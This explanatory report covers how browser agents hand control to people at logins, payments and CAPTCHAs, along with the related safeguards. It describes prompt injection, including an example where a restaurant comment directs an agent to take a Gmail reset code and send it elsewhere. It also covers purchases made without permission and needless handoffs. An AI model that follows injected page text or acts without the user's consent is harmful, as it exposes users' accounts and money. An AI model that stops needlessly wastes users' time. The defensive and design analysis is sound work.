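# Human takeover of browser agents at logins, payments and CAPTCHAs

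## How browser agents work and why they stop for a person

A browser agent is an AI system that operates websites for a user. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as booking a table or finding a flight, and the agent reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites until it finishes or cannot go on. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon all offer such agents or tools for building them. Few agents run from start to finish alone. They commonly stop at sign-in pages, checkouts and CAPTCHAs (tests to tell people from automated programs) because they need the user to type a password, approve an order or tick a box.

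A handoff is any point where the agent stops for a person to take over. If the agent fails to hand off when it should, the user can lose money or private data. Unnecessary handoffs waste the user's time, and an agent that keeps asking for help saves little work.

### The agent's loop

A language model can only produce text, so a separate program, called a harness, turns that text into clicks and keystrokes in a real browser. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the cycle. The harness sends the task to the model, which returns a list of actions, such as clicking a given point or typing a string. The harness runs the actions in order and sends back a screenshot of the result. This repeats until the model returns no more actions, only text that is either its final answer or a request to the user.

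In the simplest design, a handoff happens only if the model writes a message to the user instead of an action such as a click. A developer can also program the harness, the software that carries out the model's actions, to stop before certain actions regardless of what the model returns.

A model can observe a page through screenshots or through the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's links, buttons and fields. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, each element in the outline has a tag, so the model can click the search button by its tag, such as "ref_4", instead of finding it in a screenshot. The model falls back on screenshots for content the outline leaves out, such as interfaces drawn as images.

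Current models can return several actions at once, and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* warns developers that such a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn. For example, an agent could tick the box for the terms of sale and press "Buy" without looking at the page in between. Anthropic therefore advises developers who want human confirmation to check before each action in the batch.

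The loop also creates the main security problem. Everything the model reads on a page enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions, so text in a page or message can be written to make the agent follow someone other than its user. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic acknowledges that its model Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the user's. OpenAI tells developers to count only the user's direct instructions as permission. A model that applies this rule would not treat a banner reading "the customer has already approved this payment" as approval.

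### Remote and local browsers

When a person signs in to a website, the site starts a session, a signed-in state usually maintained through cookies, small pieces of data that the browser sends back with each request. While the session lasts, whoever controls the browser can act as the account's owner without knowing the password. How often an agent has to stop depends heavily on whose sessions it can use.

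A remote browser runs on the agent company's computers and starts with no sessions. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that keeps its own cookies and has no access to the saved passwords, open tabs or existing sign-ins on the user's device. The user signs in to each site once, and the session persists for later tasks until it expires. The task can continue after the user turns off their phone. However, a website may block the remote browser even though the same site works for the user at home.

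A local agent works in the user's existing browser. Google's auto browse feature, which lets its Gemini model operate Chrome, can reach every site where the user is signed in, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the actions happen on the user's device but the model runs in the cloud. Anthropic's coding agent also works in the user's browser, opening new tabs and sharing the browser's login, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*.

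Google's Gemini Spark uses the local browser while the user's device is awake and may move to a remote one if the user shuts the device down. Google notes that in the remote browser, the task stops at a sign-in request until the user signs in themselves. In the local browser, the user may never see that request because they are already signed in.

Some agents use a middle arrangement, a separate browser on the user's own machine. OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app includes one with its own stored state, and OpenAI offers a Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing sessions. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* announces a similar browser, which receives nothing from the user's browser unless the user chooses to share it.

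An agent interrupts the user less often when it works in a browser that is already signed in to the user's accounts, but it can also do more damage, because a prompt injection that misleads it can reach every open account. When a task requires a signed-in session, Anthropic recommends a dedicated account with few privileges.

### Takeover, confirmation and watch mode

Handoffs come in three kinds. OpenAI popularized the terms for them with Operator, a browser agent it released as a preview in January 2025.

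In a takeover, the user completes a step without the agent, either by operating the browser or by filling in a secure form, and then returns control. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator neither collected nor took screenshots of what the user entered during a takeover. The agent still receives whatever the step produced. After a sign-in, that is a live session, which gives the agent access to the account without the password.

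In a confirmation, the user approves a proposed action and the agent carries it out. The agent often also writes the description that the user relies on to decide. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes confirmation as a way for the user to check the model's work before it becomes permanent, but how well the user can check depends on what they see. In Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Nova Act* (2026), a guide to Amazon's tools for building browser agents, the reviewer sees a screenshot of the current page and chooses whether to approve or reject. A screenshot is less likely to be wrong than the model's own summary, though the reviewer can still miss an important line on a busy page.

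In watch mode, the agent works on a sensitive site only while the user is watching. The agent still chooses and carries out every action, and the user can only interrupt. The agent does not ask the user anything specific, so the user has to notice mistakes on their own. Watch mode also conflicts with the main attraction of a remote browser, which is that the user can do something else while the agent works.

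A request for input is a handoff only if the agent waits for the answer. OpenAI's successor to Operator can ask for feedback and in some cases go ahead without it, according to the entry *ChatGPT Agent* in the AI Agent Index, an outside catalogue of agents hosted at MIT. Going ahead without an answer may be harmless when the question is about formatting, but it would be a serious fault at a checkout.

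### Buying a train ticket

Suppose that a user asks an agent in a remote browser to buy a ticket to Edinburgh for Friday morning.

The railway's site first requires a login. The remote browser has no signed-in session and the password is secret, so it makes sense for the user to take over. The user enters the password, and perhaps a code from their phone, and the agent continues from the signed-in page. A local agent might find the user already signed in and skip this step.

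A takeover also fits at a CAPTCHA, but for a different reason. The website requires a human, and the user's permission does not make the agent one. Sources disagree on whether the user must solve it. *Morae* (2025) describes a research system that pauses agents so that users can make choices, and reproduces the system's safety prompt, which requires the user to complete CAPTCHAs and "I'm not a robot" boxes personally. OpenAI's guide for developers lists solving a CAPTCHA among the actions that need only the user's confirmation at the time. An agent that follows OpenAI's list can solve the CAPTCHA itself once the user agrees, which respects the user's right to decide but does not meet the website's requirement for a human.

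The search then returns a cheap ticket tied to one train and a more expensive one valid all day. The user never mentioned flexibility. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants often left preferences unstated, such as the brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent act against them. The choice of fare involves no secret and nothing is final yet, so a takeover would be excessive. The agent can instead use a confirmation with options, presenting both fares for the user to choose between. Amazon's approval screen allows this, since it can offer several predefined choices as well as yes or no. The prompt in *Morae*, by contrast, rules out confirmations before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. An agent that followed it strictly might choose a fare itself and show it to the user only at the final check.

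Payment has two steps: agreeing to the purchase, such as a particular train at a particular price, and proving to the bank that the cardholder is present. A confirmation is enough for the first step, and OpenAI has its cloud browser ask in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. For the second, the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that operates apps, requires the model to return control to the user before any payment password, fingerprint, face check or text-message code. Some developers prefer the user to take over for both steps. In Chrome, for example, the user has to press the buy button, as 9to5Google reported. A developer could also add watch mode for the entire checkout to either arrangement.

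### Why the agent stops

Four reasons for stopping run through this example, and they call for different remedies.

Keeping a secret from the model depends largely on how the secret reaches the website. If a password can get there without passing through the model, the user does not need to operate the browser at all. Google's password manager, for example, helps sign in to a site with the user's permission, and Google states that the manager does not share the password with Gemini.

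Even an agent that never misread a page would need the user's consent to a commitment such as a purchase, because it would not know whether the user wanted to spend the money. Users can give some consent in advance. OpenAI treats prior approval as sufficient for logging in to a site that the user asked to visit, or for uploading a file, but wants a new confirmation for financial transactions.

Neither the user nor the agent's developer controls whether a website requires a human. Even if an agent can solve a challenge such as a CAPTCHA, the site still requires a person, and sites can block automated visitors altogether.

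Of the reasons agents stop for a person, needing help when stuck is the most likely to become less common as agents improve. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, users stepped in when the agent picked the wrong element, repeated a useless action or acted too early, for example by choosing a location filter before it had finished the product search. When an agent kept repeating itself, users took a few corrective steps to get the task moving again. The users noticed these problems themselves, which suggests that an agent can be stuck without detecting it.

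An agent can stop for several of these reasons at once. For example, the code that a bank sends to a phone is a secret, a sign of consent and a check that a particular person is present.

### Counting missed and needless handoffs

An agent can fail to stop when it should (a missed handoff) or stop when it does not need the user (a needless handoff). Google lists both as known mistakes of Gemini in Chrome, which might complete a purchase without permission or ask the user to take over a step it can normally do.

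Recall and precision measure these errors. Recall is the share of necessary handoffs that the agent made. Precision is the share of the agent's handoffs that were necessary. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 steps, 50 of which need a person.

| Agent's setting | Needed handoffs made | Missed handoffs | Needless handoffs | Steps rightly done alone | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
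| Stops sparingly | 40 | 10 | 10 | 940 | 40/50 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| Stops readily | 48 | 2 | 72 | 878 | 48/50 = 96% | 48/120 = 40% |

The more cautious setting prevents eight missed handoffs but adds 62 needless ones. Harmless steps far outnumber risky ones, so even a little more caution makes the agent stop at many of them. An agent that stopped at all 1,000 steps would reach 100% recall and 5% precision. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode close to this, in which the agent asks for approval before each action. A model that is better at telling risky steps from harmless ones can improve both measures, but a developer who only makes the agent more cautious raises recall by interrupting the user more often.

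Whether the eight justify the 62 depends on how much harm the eight would have done, which neither measure includes. Being charged for ten unwanted train tickets, for example, is worse than the nuisance of ten unwanted cookie settings.

OpenAI's advice to developers is "Do not ask early": the agent should do as much safe work as it can before it pauses. But OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, so asking just before pressing "Submit" is too late.

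Deciding which 50 steps belong in the first group is harder. OpenAI trained Operator to request a takeover for logins, but its developer guide lets an agent log in without asking again if the user's prompt allowed it. Anthropic explains how developers can put a username and password in the prompt, and warns about prompt injection. An agent that signs in by itself has missed a handoff under Operator's rule but not under the other two, so a recall figure means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

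Each kind of evidence answers a different part of the question. Product documentation shows what a company designed its agent to do, but not how often the agent does it. Developers' own tests measure how often, but on cases and under rules that the developers chose. Independent tests can compare several agents on the same cases, usually on sites built for the test. CAPTCHA experiments can show whether an agent can solve a challenge and, separately, whether it hands the challenge to a person. Only studies of people can measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions shown to users that they notice and stop. Reports from everyday use reveal delays and failures that nobody thought to test for, but they rarely include a count of successful tasks.

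## Product documentation: how the user takes control to sign in

An agent in a remote browser stops most predictably at a login page. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Amazon explain in help pages and developer guides how a person takes over to sign in. These documents describe how the products are meant to work and report no trials.

### The seven steps of a takeover

The designs differ in detail, but a complete sign-in takeover runs as follows.

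1. Detect the login page. The model may recognize it from a screenshot or the page's text, or a developer who knows the site may write the stop into the code.
2. Pause. The agent plans from its last view of the page, so it has to stop before anyone else touches the browser. Amazon's *Nova Act SDK*, the documentation for a toolkit for building browser agents, warns developers not to interact with the browser while the model is working, because the model will not know what they changed.
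3. Notify the user. A message in the chat is enough for someone who is watching. Someone who has walked away needs an email or an alert on their phone.
4. Pass control. The user receives either a live picture of the remote browser that responds to their mouse and keyboard, or a form to fill in.
5. Withhold the input. The software keeps what the user types out of the screenshots and text that go to the model.
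6. Detect completion. The user presses a button, or the software watches the page for a sign that the login worked.
7. Resume. The agent takes a fresh look at the page and continues the task.

If detection fails, the agent may try to log in by itself or give up on the site. If resumption fails, the user has signed in for nothing. The user will probably notice either of these. If the product fails to withhold the password, the user is less likely to notice, because the login succeeds and the task continues. Users therefore depend most on the company's assurances for that step.

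### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI first released the sequence with Operator in January 2025. Operator worked in a remote browser, and the user could take control at any time. OpenAI also trained the model to prompt the user to take over at logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, so detecting these steps depended on the model's assessment of each page.

OpenAI moved Operator's main functions into ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, according to the agent's release notes. The takeover process changed little. The agent paused at a login, the user chose "Take over browser" from a menu, and screenshots stopped until the user returned control. Plus subscribers had 40 agent messages a month, but authentication steps did not count toward that limit, according to OpenAI's help page for the agent.

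OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and now directs users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that it introduced on 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. At first, Work's cloud browser could not sign in to websites. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (26 August 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier documentation ruled out the browser accepting credentials, using password managers or signing in anywhere.

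Some users of ChatGPT agent noticed the loss. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, an undated thread on OpenAI's community forum, one person wrote that Work could open LinkedIn but could not get past the login. Another signed in to a test site by hand in the cloud browser, but Work still would not operate the site. When the user asked why, ChatGPT answered that it had to stop controlling any page after sign-in, unless the browser offered a dedicated secure sign-in function.

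A model's explanation of its own restrictions is weak evidence, though this one fits the documentation that Notebookcheck describes. If it was accurate, OpenAI's software did not allow the agent to use the session after the user had signed in.

On 25 August 2026, OpenAI added sign-in to the cloud browser for some websites. OpenAI names only the Plus and Pro plans as having this feature, although other paid plans include the cloud browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no further change to browser sign-in between 21 September and 30 October 2026.

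Signing in works more simply in OpenAI's desktop app than in the cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the user and ChatGPT see the same page, and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in. The browser runs on the user's own computer, so OpenAI does not need to stream the screen from a remote machine or send the password to one. The cloud browser needs a more elaborate design because it runs in a data center, while the user may be on a phone.

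### Direct control and the secure form

Operator and ChatGPT agent let the user directly control the remote browser. The user saw the page, clicked in its fields and typed. OpenAI protected the password by pausing the screenshots.

With direct control, the user can complete almost any login, including one with an account chooser, an unusual security question or a CAPTCHA. But the protection lasts only while the user has control. If the user makes a password visible or leaves a list of recovery codes open before returning control, the next screenshot could include the secret. Amazon similarly warns developers that if they tell Nova Act to act on a screen that displays sensitive information, the screenshots will include it.

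The agent also keeps taking screenshots once it is inside the account. ChatGPT agent kept them in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. If a user took over to sign in to a bank, the screenshots would have left out the password but still included the balance on the next page.

The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work uses a secure form instead. When the agent reaches a supported sign-in page, it pauses and the user enters a username and password in the form, which sends them to the remote browser without passing them through the model. OpenAI states that the model cannot see them and that ChatGPT does not store them. It also states in its release notes that it does not use them to train models. A password manager can fill in the username and password, so the user does not have to type a long password into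 a streamed image of a web page on a phone.

When the user takes direct control, OpenAI has to stop viewing the browser at the right time to protect the password. The form lets the model keep its view of the browser, provided that the software never sends it the contents of the fields. Websites normally mask a password as dots but often display a username in full, so the software also has to hide or delay part of what appears on the page. OpenAI's help page does not explain how the software does this.

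OpenAI says that credentials go "directly to the remote browser", which runs on a computer that OpenAI provides and controls. The password bypasses the model, but the user still has to trust OpenAI not to keep it.

All these assurances come from OpenAI. Notebookcheck's article explains them clearly, but it relies on the documentation and reports no technical test. An outsider could sign in to a throwaway account with a unique password and later look for that password in ChatGPT's answers. Finding it would prove a leak, but not finding it would prove little, because a convincing check would need access to OpenAI's systems to see what they had recorded.

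ChatGPT Work still allows direct control. If the agent gets stuck, it asks the user to take over the cloud browser on a phone or computer, and the user can also ask for a takeover link. For this kind of takeover, OpenAI does not repeat its earlier assurance that screenshots stop. A user who takes over because the form cannot handle a login page may therefore not get the same protection that the form offers.

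### Phishing checks and security codes

A person who logs in to a railway's site has usually typed the address or followed a bookmark. An agent, however, asks the user to log in to a page that the user did not choose. A poor search result or a prompt injection might have led the agent to a copy of the site built to collect passwords. The secure form could make the deception more convincing, because ChatGPT would be presenting the form.

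OpenAI uses another model to review each sign-in request before the user sees it. This model checks the request, and the place where the user's information will go, for signs of phishing or deception. The user can then look at the website's address and a preview of its sign-in form, or open the live site to inspect it.

A separate reviewer is useful because an agent that has been fooled cannot approve its own request. But the reviewer is also a model, and OpenAI does not report how many fake pages it misses or how many real ones it stops. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards do not remove every risk. The preview helps only if the user knows the correct address and takes the time to compare it.

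Many sites also require a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a text message or an authenticator app. OpenAI tells users that they may have to enter one during sign-in. These codes usually expire within minutes, so the user has to be available with their phone when the site prompts for one. A user who hands off the task and leaves right after entering the password may return to an expired code and a stalled task.

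OpenAI promises that the model cannot see the username and password the user enters, but does not mention the security code. The omission may be harmless, since a code normally works only once and is of little use without the password. OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation, where the model would read them.

An agent with access to the user's email can also read codes sent there without the user's help, so such a code no longer proves that the user is present. In OpenAI's example of a prompt injection against ChatGPT agent, a malicious comment on a restaurant page directs the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website.

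### One sign-in, many later tasks

Suppose the user from the train-ticket example signs in to the railway's site through the cloud browser to buy one ticket to Edinburgh. A month later, they ask the agent to look up a refund. If the session is still active, the agent is already signed in to the account and the user sees no login request.

The user signed in to make one purchase, but an ordinary session cookie is not limited to that purpose. It gives access to the saved payment cards, past journeys and home address as well as the ticket-buying page. As Notebookcheck points out, the cookie also makes the second factor unnecessary, and it is now stored on a computer that the user cannot see.

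Two other checks remain, but they cover less than a login does. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it visits a new website in the cloud browser. The user can let ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Once the user has allowed the railway's site, it is no longer new, so this check no longer applies. ChatGPT also asks for confirmation before consequential actions such as payments, but reading messages or account details doesn't commit the user to anything. A later task could therefore read private information without a handoff.

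Users of ChatGPT agent could schedule a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. The agent's cookies also persisted, so a single takeover to log in could support a series of visits, most of them while the user was doing something else, until the site ended the session.

Persistent sessions also make it easier to act in the wrong account. Someone with a personal and a work account on the same site would normally notice which one they were using when signing in, but they don't see a login page if an old session is still open. OpenAI advises users of the desktop browser to check the active account before they let ChatGPT continue.

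The user can end a session by clearing site data in ChatGPT's settings, for one site or for all sites. The user will then have to take over again to sign in when a task next uses that site. This may be worth the trouble for a bank or an email account, but repeated logins would protect very little on a site that only tracks parcels.

Persistent login sessions make takeover counts hard to interpret. If an agent asked the user to log in ten times in its first week and twice in its second, it may have asked less often only because eight sessions were still live, even if its ability to recognize login pages hadn't changed.

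### Cloudflare Browser Run

Developers who build their own agents must also build the takeover sequence or use a company's tools for it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers remote browsers called Browser Run. In April 2026, it demonstrated an agent that searched Amazon, picked a product and asked for human help when the purchase required authentication (Cloudflare, 2026).

At that time, a developer's program had to manage the handoff itself by sending a person a link to the live browser, then repeatedly checking the page for signs that they had finished. In July 2026, Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds structured handoff for Human in the Loop* announced commands to formally pause and resume a run. Cloudflare said it added them because one login wall or unexpected prompt could make an entire run fail.

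Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes the procedure. The program first starts listening for a completion signal, since it could miss one sent earlier. It requests a link to the live browser and sends it to a person, for example through the messaging service Slack. It then issues the handoff command with an instruction such as "Please log in with your GitHub credentials". The person opens the link, signs in and selects "Done" or "Failed". The program receives the signal and either continues or handles the failure.

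Browser Run sends the completion signal both when the person finishes and when the handoff times out, so the program has to read the result in the signal to tell which happened. A program that ignored the result would carry on after a timeout with the browser still signed out.

Pressing "Done" shows only that the person believes they have signed in. They might press it before the site has finished loading, or after signing in to the wrong account. The older method of checking the page gives firmer evidence. Cloudflare's sample program, for example, waits for text to appear in a hidden username field on GitHub's page, which stays empty until someone signs in. But this check works only on GitHub and would break if GitHub changed its pages. A developer could use both methods, waiting for the person to press "Done" and then checking the page.

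Browser Run does not detect when the user needs to sign in. In Cloudflare's sample, the developer wrote the program to go straight to GitHub's login page, so the agent doesn't have to recognize it. An agent browsing unfamiliar sites still has to decide when to issue the command.

Cloudflare recommends handoffs for credentials that developers do not want to give to their programs. The person types the password in the browser, so the program never needs a copy. OpenAI said that Operator automatically stopped taking screenshots during a handoff, but Cloudflare describes no similar feature. Browser Run can also record sessions, saving the state of each page for later replay. A developer who uses recordings would have to find out what they capture while a person is typing a password.

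### Amazon Nova Act

Amazon's Nova Act relies more on its model to detect when a human is needed. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, Nova Act automatically turns to a human when it cannot resolve a situation or when someone requests it. AWS gives no success rate for this capability.

The Nova Act toolkit has one function for approvals and another for takeovers, and the developer writes the code inside each. When the model needs a person to take control, Nova Act calls the takeover function with a message, and the agent waits until the function returns an answer.

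AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* (2026) recommends a ready-made service for human handoffs that alerts people by Slack or email and streams the live browser to whoever responds. AWS calls this service "managed", but also states that it does not provide human handoffs as a managed AWS service. The developer installs the software in their own AWS account.

AWS calls the people who respond to requests "supervisors" and gives them a dashboard of pending and past requests. In a business, the person who signs in may therefore be an employee who oversees many automated tasks and did not ask for this one. They need the right credentials and a message with the account to sign in to and the reason the agent needs it.

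Nova Act also lets a developer keep a password from the model without a takeover. The developer asks the agent to enter the username and click on the password field. Ordinary code then types the password, which it either requests from a person at the keyboard or reads from a stored setting, and the developer tells the agent to sign in. In Amazon's example, the instruction to the model includes the username, so this method hides less than OpenAI promises to hide with its secure form. If the code reads a stored password, no person takes part in the login, and the developer's earlier decision to store the password replaces the user's consent at the time of login.

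Unlike ChatGPT's cloud browser, Nova Act normally discards a login when it closes the browser. Developers who want fewer takeovers have to turn on persistence. One of Amazon's sample programs opens a browser, prompts the developer to log in to their websites and press Enter, and saves the logins for future runs.

Nova Act can save a session's cookies either in an unencrypted file on the developer's machine, accessible only to the file's owner, or in encrypted form in Amazon's cloud. By default, both options restore cookies but not local storage, where websites can also keep data in a browser. Amazon considers cookies sufficient for most logins, but if a site keeps its login in local storage, the user may have to take over again even though the developer saved the session.

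### Timeouts, lost state and failed resumption

A paused agent depends on the request to the person, the link to the browser, the browser itself and the website's login page, each of which can expire at a different time. Cloudflare's documentation gives expiry times for the request and the link.

| What expires | If the developer sets no limit | Longest setting | Cloudflare's login example |
|---|---|---|---|
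| The handoff request | It never expires | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The link to the live browser | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 5 minutes |

In the login example, the link expires halfway through the handoff. Someone who first opened the message after seven minutes would find an expired link, and the program would wait another three minutes for an answer they could no longer give. If the developer sets neither limit, the link expires after five minutes but the request stays open indefinitely. A developer can avoid this mismatch by making the link last at least as long as the request, or by sending a new link when the old one expires.

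Cloudflare suggests allowing two to three minutes for a quick action such as ticking a box, and 10 to 15 for a long form. Those limits suit a person who is ready and waiting, but would often be too short for a user who had left the agent to work alone. AWS advises developers to allow more time for logins than for CAPTCHAs, and to plan for requests that time out or that a person rejects.

The browser can also close before the person finishes, for example while they are typing a security code. Browserless, another company that rents out remote browsers, warns developers in *Hybrid Automation* that the time limit on its live link does not keep the browser running. The developer has to maintain the connection or arrange to reconnect, and the link stops working when the browser session ends.

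If the browser is lost, the agent's unfinished work can be lost along with the login. The website may hold a filled basket, a chosen seat or a half-completed form only in the open page, and saved cookies can restore the signed-in account without restoring the form. Even if the browser stays open, a site may send the user to its home page after login, and the agent then has to navigate back to where it was.

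OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT agent tried to continue from its earlier state after the user returned control, but sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the user to take over again. OpenAI did not state how often this happened. To the user, the repeated request would be a needless handoff because they had already done what the agent asked, although the agent might have had no other way to proceed.

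An agent can waste fewer steps by checking whether the user is logged in before it resumes. Amazon shows developers how to ask the Nova Act model "Am I logged in?" and get a yes-or-no answer that their program can act on. The model can misjudge the page, but a wrong "no" leads only to another check or another request to the user, while an agent that never checks may spend many steps on a page that still requires a password.

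The working time that Nova Act reports for an agent excludes any wait for a person, so developers can't use that figure alone to measure how long takeovers delay a task. In Amazon's example, the agent worked for 28.3 seconds and waited 4.5 seconds for a person, so the task took 32.8 seconds from start to finish.

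## Product documentation: approving purchases and watching sensitive sites

A browser agent signed in to a shop that has the user's card on file may need only one more click to spend the user's money. Companies treat that click differently. ChatGPT's cloud browser places an order after the user approves it in the chat. Google's Gemini fills the basket in Chrome and leaves the user to place the order. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases.

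### The user places the order

Suppose the agent from the train-ticket example has put a £62 ticket to Edinburgh in the basket. In Chrome, it would continue to the payment page, stop and offer the user a "Take over task" button. The user would then see the railway's own checkout page and press the buy button. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives an example from Google's Chrome security team in which an agent shopping for T-shirts lists its steps in a panel beside the shop's page, then asks the user to finish.

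The user sees the shop's own page rather than the agent's summary of it, so they can catch any error the page displays, such as a ticket for the wrong day, a second passenger or unwanted travel insurance. They cannot see a cheaper train that the agent overlooked earlier. If a prompt injection led the agent to a fake shop, the checkout page may look normal, and the user would have to notice the wrong web address.

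Operator asked the user to take over to enter payment details, and OpenAI said it should also ask for approval before submitting an order. A user could therefore type the card number, approve the purchase, and let the agent submit the order.

### The agent places the order after approval

In ChatGPT's cloud browser, OpenAI requires the user only to approve a purchase, and the agent makes the final click. The desktop app also asks before purchases, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

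The user can answer the confirmation request from a phone without opening the shop's page, which is convenient but leaves them relying on the agent's message. If the agent mistook a Saturday ticket in the basket for a Friday one, it will probably write Friday in the message too. The user can more easily catch a wrong choice that the agent describes accurately, such as a non-refundable fare when they needed a flexible one. OpenAI advises users to check screenshots and website addresses as well as the confirmation request. These checks give the user much of the information the checkout page would have shown, but take away some of the convenience.

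The details of an order can also change between the agent's request for approval and the purchase. A user who answers an hour later may be approving a fare that has gone up. In sample instructions for developers, Google tells the agent to get the latest view of the screen after the user confirms. The instructions do not include a step for comparing the new price with the one the user approved, although a careful developer would add one.

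### The user authorizes a purchase in advance

A user could instead set limits at the start and let the agent buy whenever it finds something that fits. For the train journey, the limits might be one standard ticket to Edinburgh, leaving before noon on Friday, for no more than £70. The user sees and agrees to these terms first. The agent or the shop's software then completes the order without anyone approving the particular ticket, and the user sees a receipt afterwards.

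*Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, an article by the consultancy Reply, describes two versions of agentic checkout. The first uses mandates (recorded authorizations to pay) under AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents. The second uses merchant-initiated transactions, in which a shop charges a card under an earlier agreement without the cardholder taking part at the time. Reply says the second needs "explicit, agent-scoped consent".

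The limits help most if a payment company or shop checks them, since an agent that misreads prices could also misread its own spending limit. Software outside the agent can reject an £85 fare every time, but it would allow a £65 ticket from an inconvenient station unless the user had ruled that station out. The user discovers errors within the limits only from the receipt, and then has to seek a refund or ask the bank to reverse the payment. The law firm Ashurst expects that shops and payment companies may see more of these disputes in the near term when agents fail to deliver what users wanted.

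Advance authorization is still more an industry plan than a common feature of browser agents. Reply cautions that not every shop will fully support AP2 by 2026 and sees Click to Pay, an existing card checkout standard, as a stopgap. In *The new era of browsing*, Google announced Chrome support for a different standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target so that agents can deal with shops more smoothly. Google and OpenAI still want the user involved at the moment of purchase.

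### When the bank requires a person

After the agent or the user presses the buy button, the bank may ask for proof that the cardholder is taking part. In the EU, this follows from strong customer authentication, a rule in the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). Ganado Advocates' *EBA Q&A clarifies strong customer authentication requirements in open banking solutions* explains that the rule requires two or more independent factors to verify a person's identity for online payments or access to a payment account.

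The factors have to come from different categories:

- Knowledge is something the person knows, such as a password or PIN.
- Possession is something the person has, such as a phone registered with the bank.
- Inherence is something the person is, such as a fingerprint or face.

According to the law firm Ashurst, when an AI agent initiates a payment for someone, the payer's payment provider, usually a bank, has to authenticate the payer unless an exemption or exclusion applies. The UK has kept this requirement. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, says the EU has no special regime for payments by agents.

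Under this requirement, the bank needs evidence about the payer, which a person generally has to provide however accurate or well behaved the agent is. The agent might have the user's password, but it has no fingerprint, and the registered phone is normally with the user. The user's approval in ChatGPT does not help either, because the bank never receives it.

A user who approves an order in the chat may therefore get two requests, one from the agent and one from the bank. If they answer the agent and put the phone away, they may miss the bank's request, and the payment then fails. The bank's request can also serve as a check on the agent, because banking apps commonly show the merchant and the amount, neither of which the agent wrote. The user might notice an £85 charge or an unfamiliar merchant this way, but not a ticket for the wrong day.

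Ashurst notes that strong customer authentication also applies when an agent sets up a mandate for merchant-initiated transactions. The person proves their identity once, when authorizing the payments in advance, and the shop can later charge the card without the person present. Exemptions may also let a bank approve some other payments without authentication, so a developer cannot rely on the bank to stop every wrong order.

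The same rule applies to account access. An agent that tries to open a bank's website may need the user's phone before it reaches any payment.

### How watch mode worked in Operator and Atlas

Watch mode made the agent's progress depend on the user's presence, whereas the previous designs all have the user make a decision at one point in the task. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the agent's risks and safeguards, Operator paused automatically on certain websites when the user became inactive or left the page. The user could resume the task after returning.

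OpenAI chose sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email services, where the agent might accidentally share private information. In its Gmail example, the warning said that the site handles sensitive data and that the user should monitor mail.google.com if they wanted the task to resume. It also included a suggestion to enlarge the view of Operator's browser. The user could choose "Keep paused" or "Monitor task".

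Software can detect inactivity or a change of page, but these are rough signs of whether someone is paying attention. A user who moved the mouse occasionally during a phone call might have counted as present. Watch mode could ensure that someone had the page open, but not that they would notice a wrong recipient in the two seconds before an email was sent. Studies of attention, covered later, suggest how large the gap may be between having a page open and noticing an error on it.

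OpenAI also treated watch mode as a defense against prompt injection. In pre-release tests, one attack that OpenAI considered truly concerning still succeeded against the trained model. A separate monitoring system caught that attack, and OpenAI noted that watch mode also covered it.

ChatGPT agent inherited the feature, which OpenAI described as requiring the user's supervision on certain sites. The AI Agent Index instead records it as applying to sensitive tasks. The difference matters because a program can recognize a site from its address but would need a model to judge whether a task is sensitive.

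Atlas, OpenAI's web browser built around ChatGPT, had a similar safeguard. OpenAI said in *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* that the agent would pause on specific sensitive sites, such as financial institutions, to ensure the user was watching. It did not define "watching", so the pause may have worked differently from Operator's.

### Whether OpenAI still uses watch mode

OpenAI has now withdrawn Atlas, as well as Operator and ChatGPT agent. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working, and *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms the withdrawal. OpenAI directed Atlas users to the ChatGPT desktop app and to a Chrome extension or sidebar.

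OpenAI documents no watch mode for the cloud browser, which keeps working between its requests to the user whether or not anyone is watching. Operator had a watch mode and also used a remote browser, so running in the cloud does not rule one out. OpenAI could let the cloud browser work alone on a shop's website and make it wait for the user on a bank's, but its help page does not describe this.

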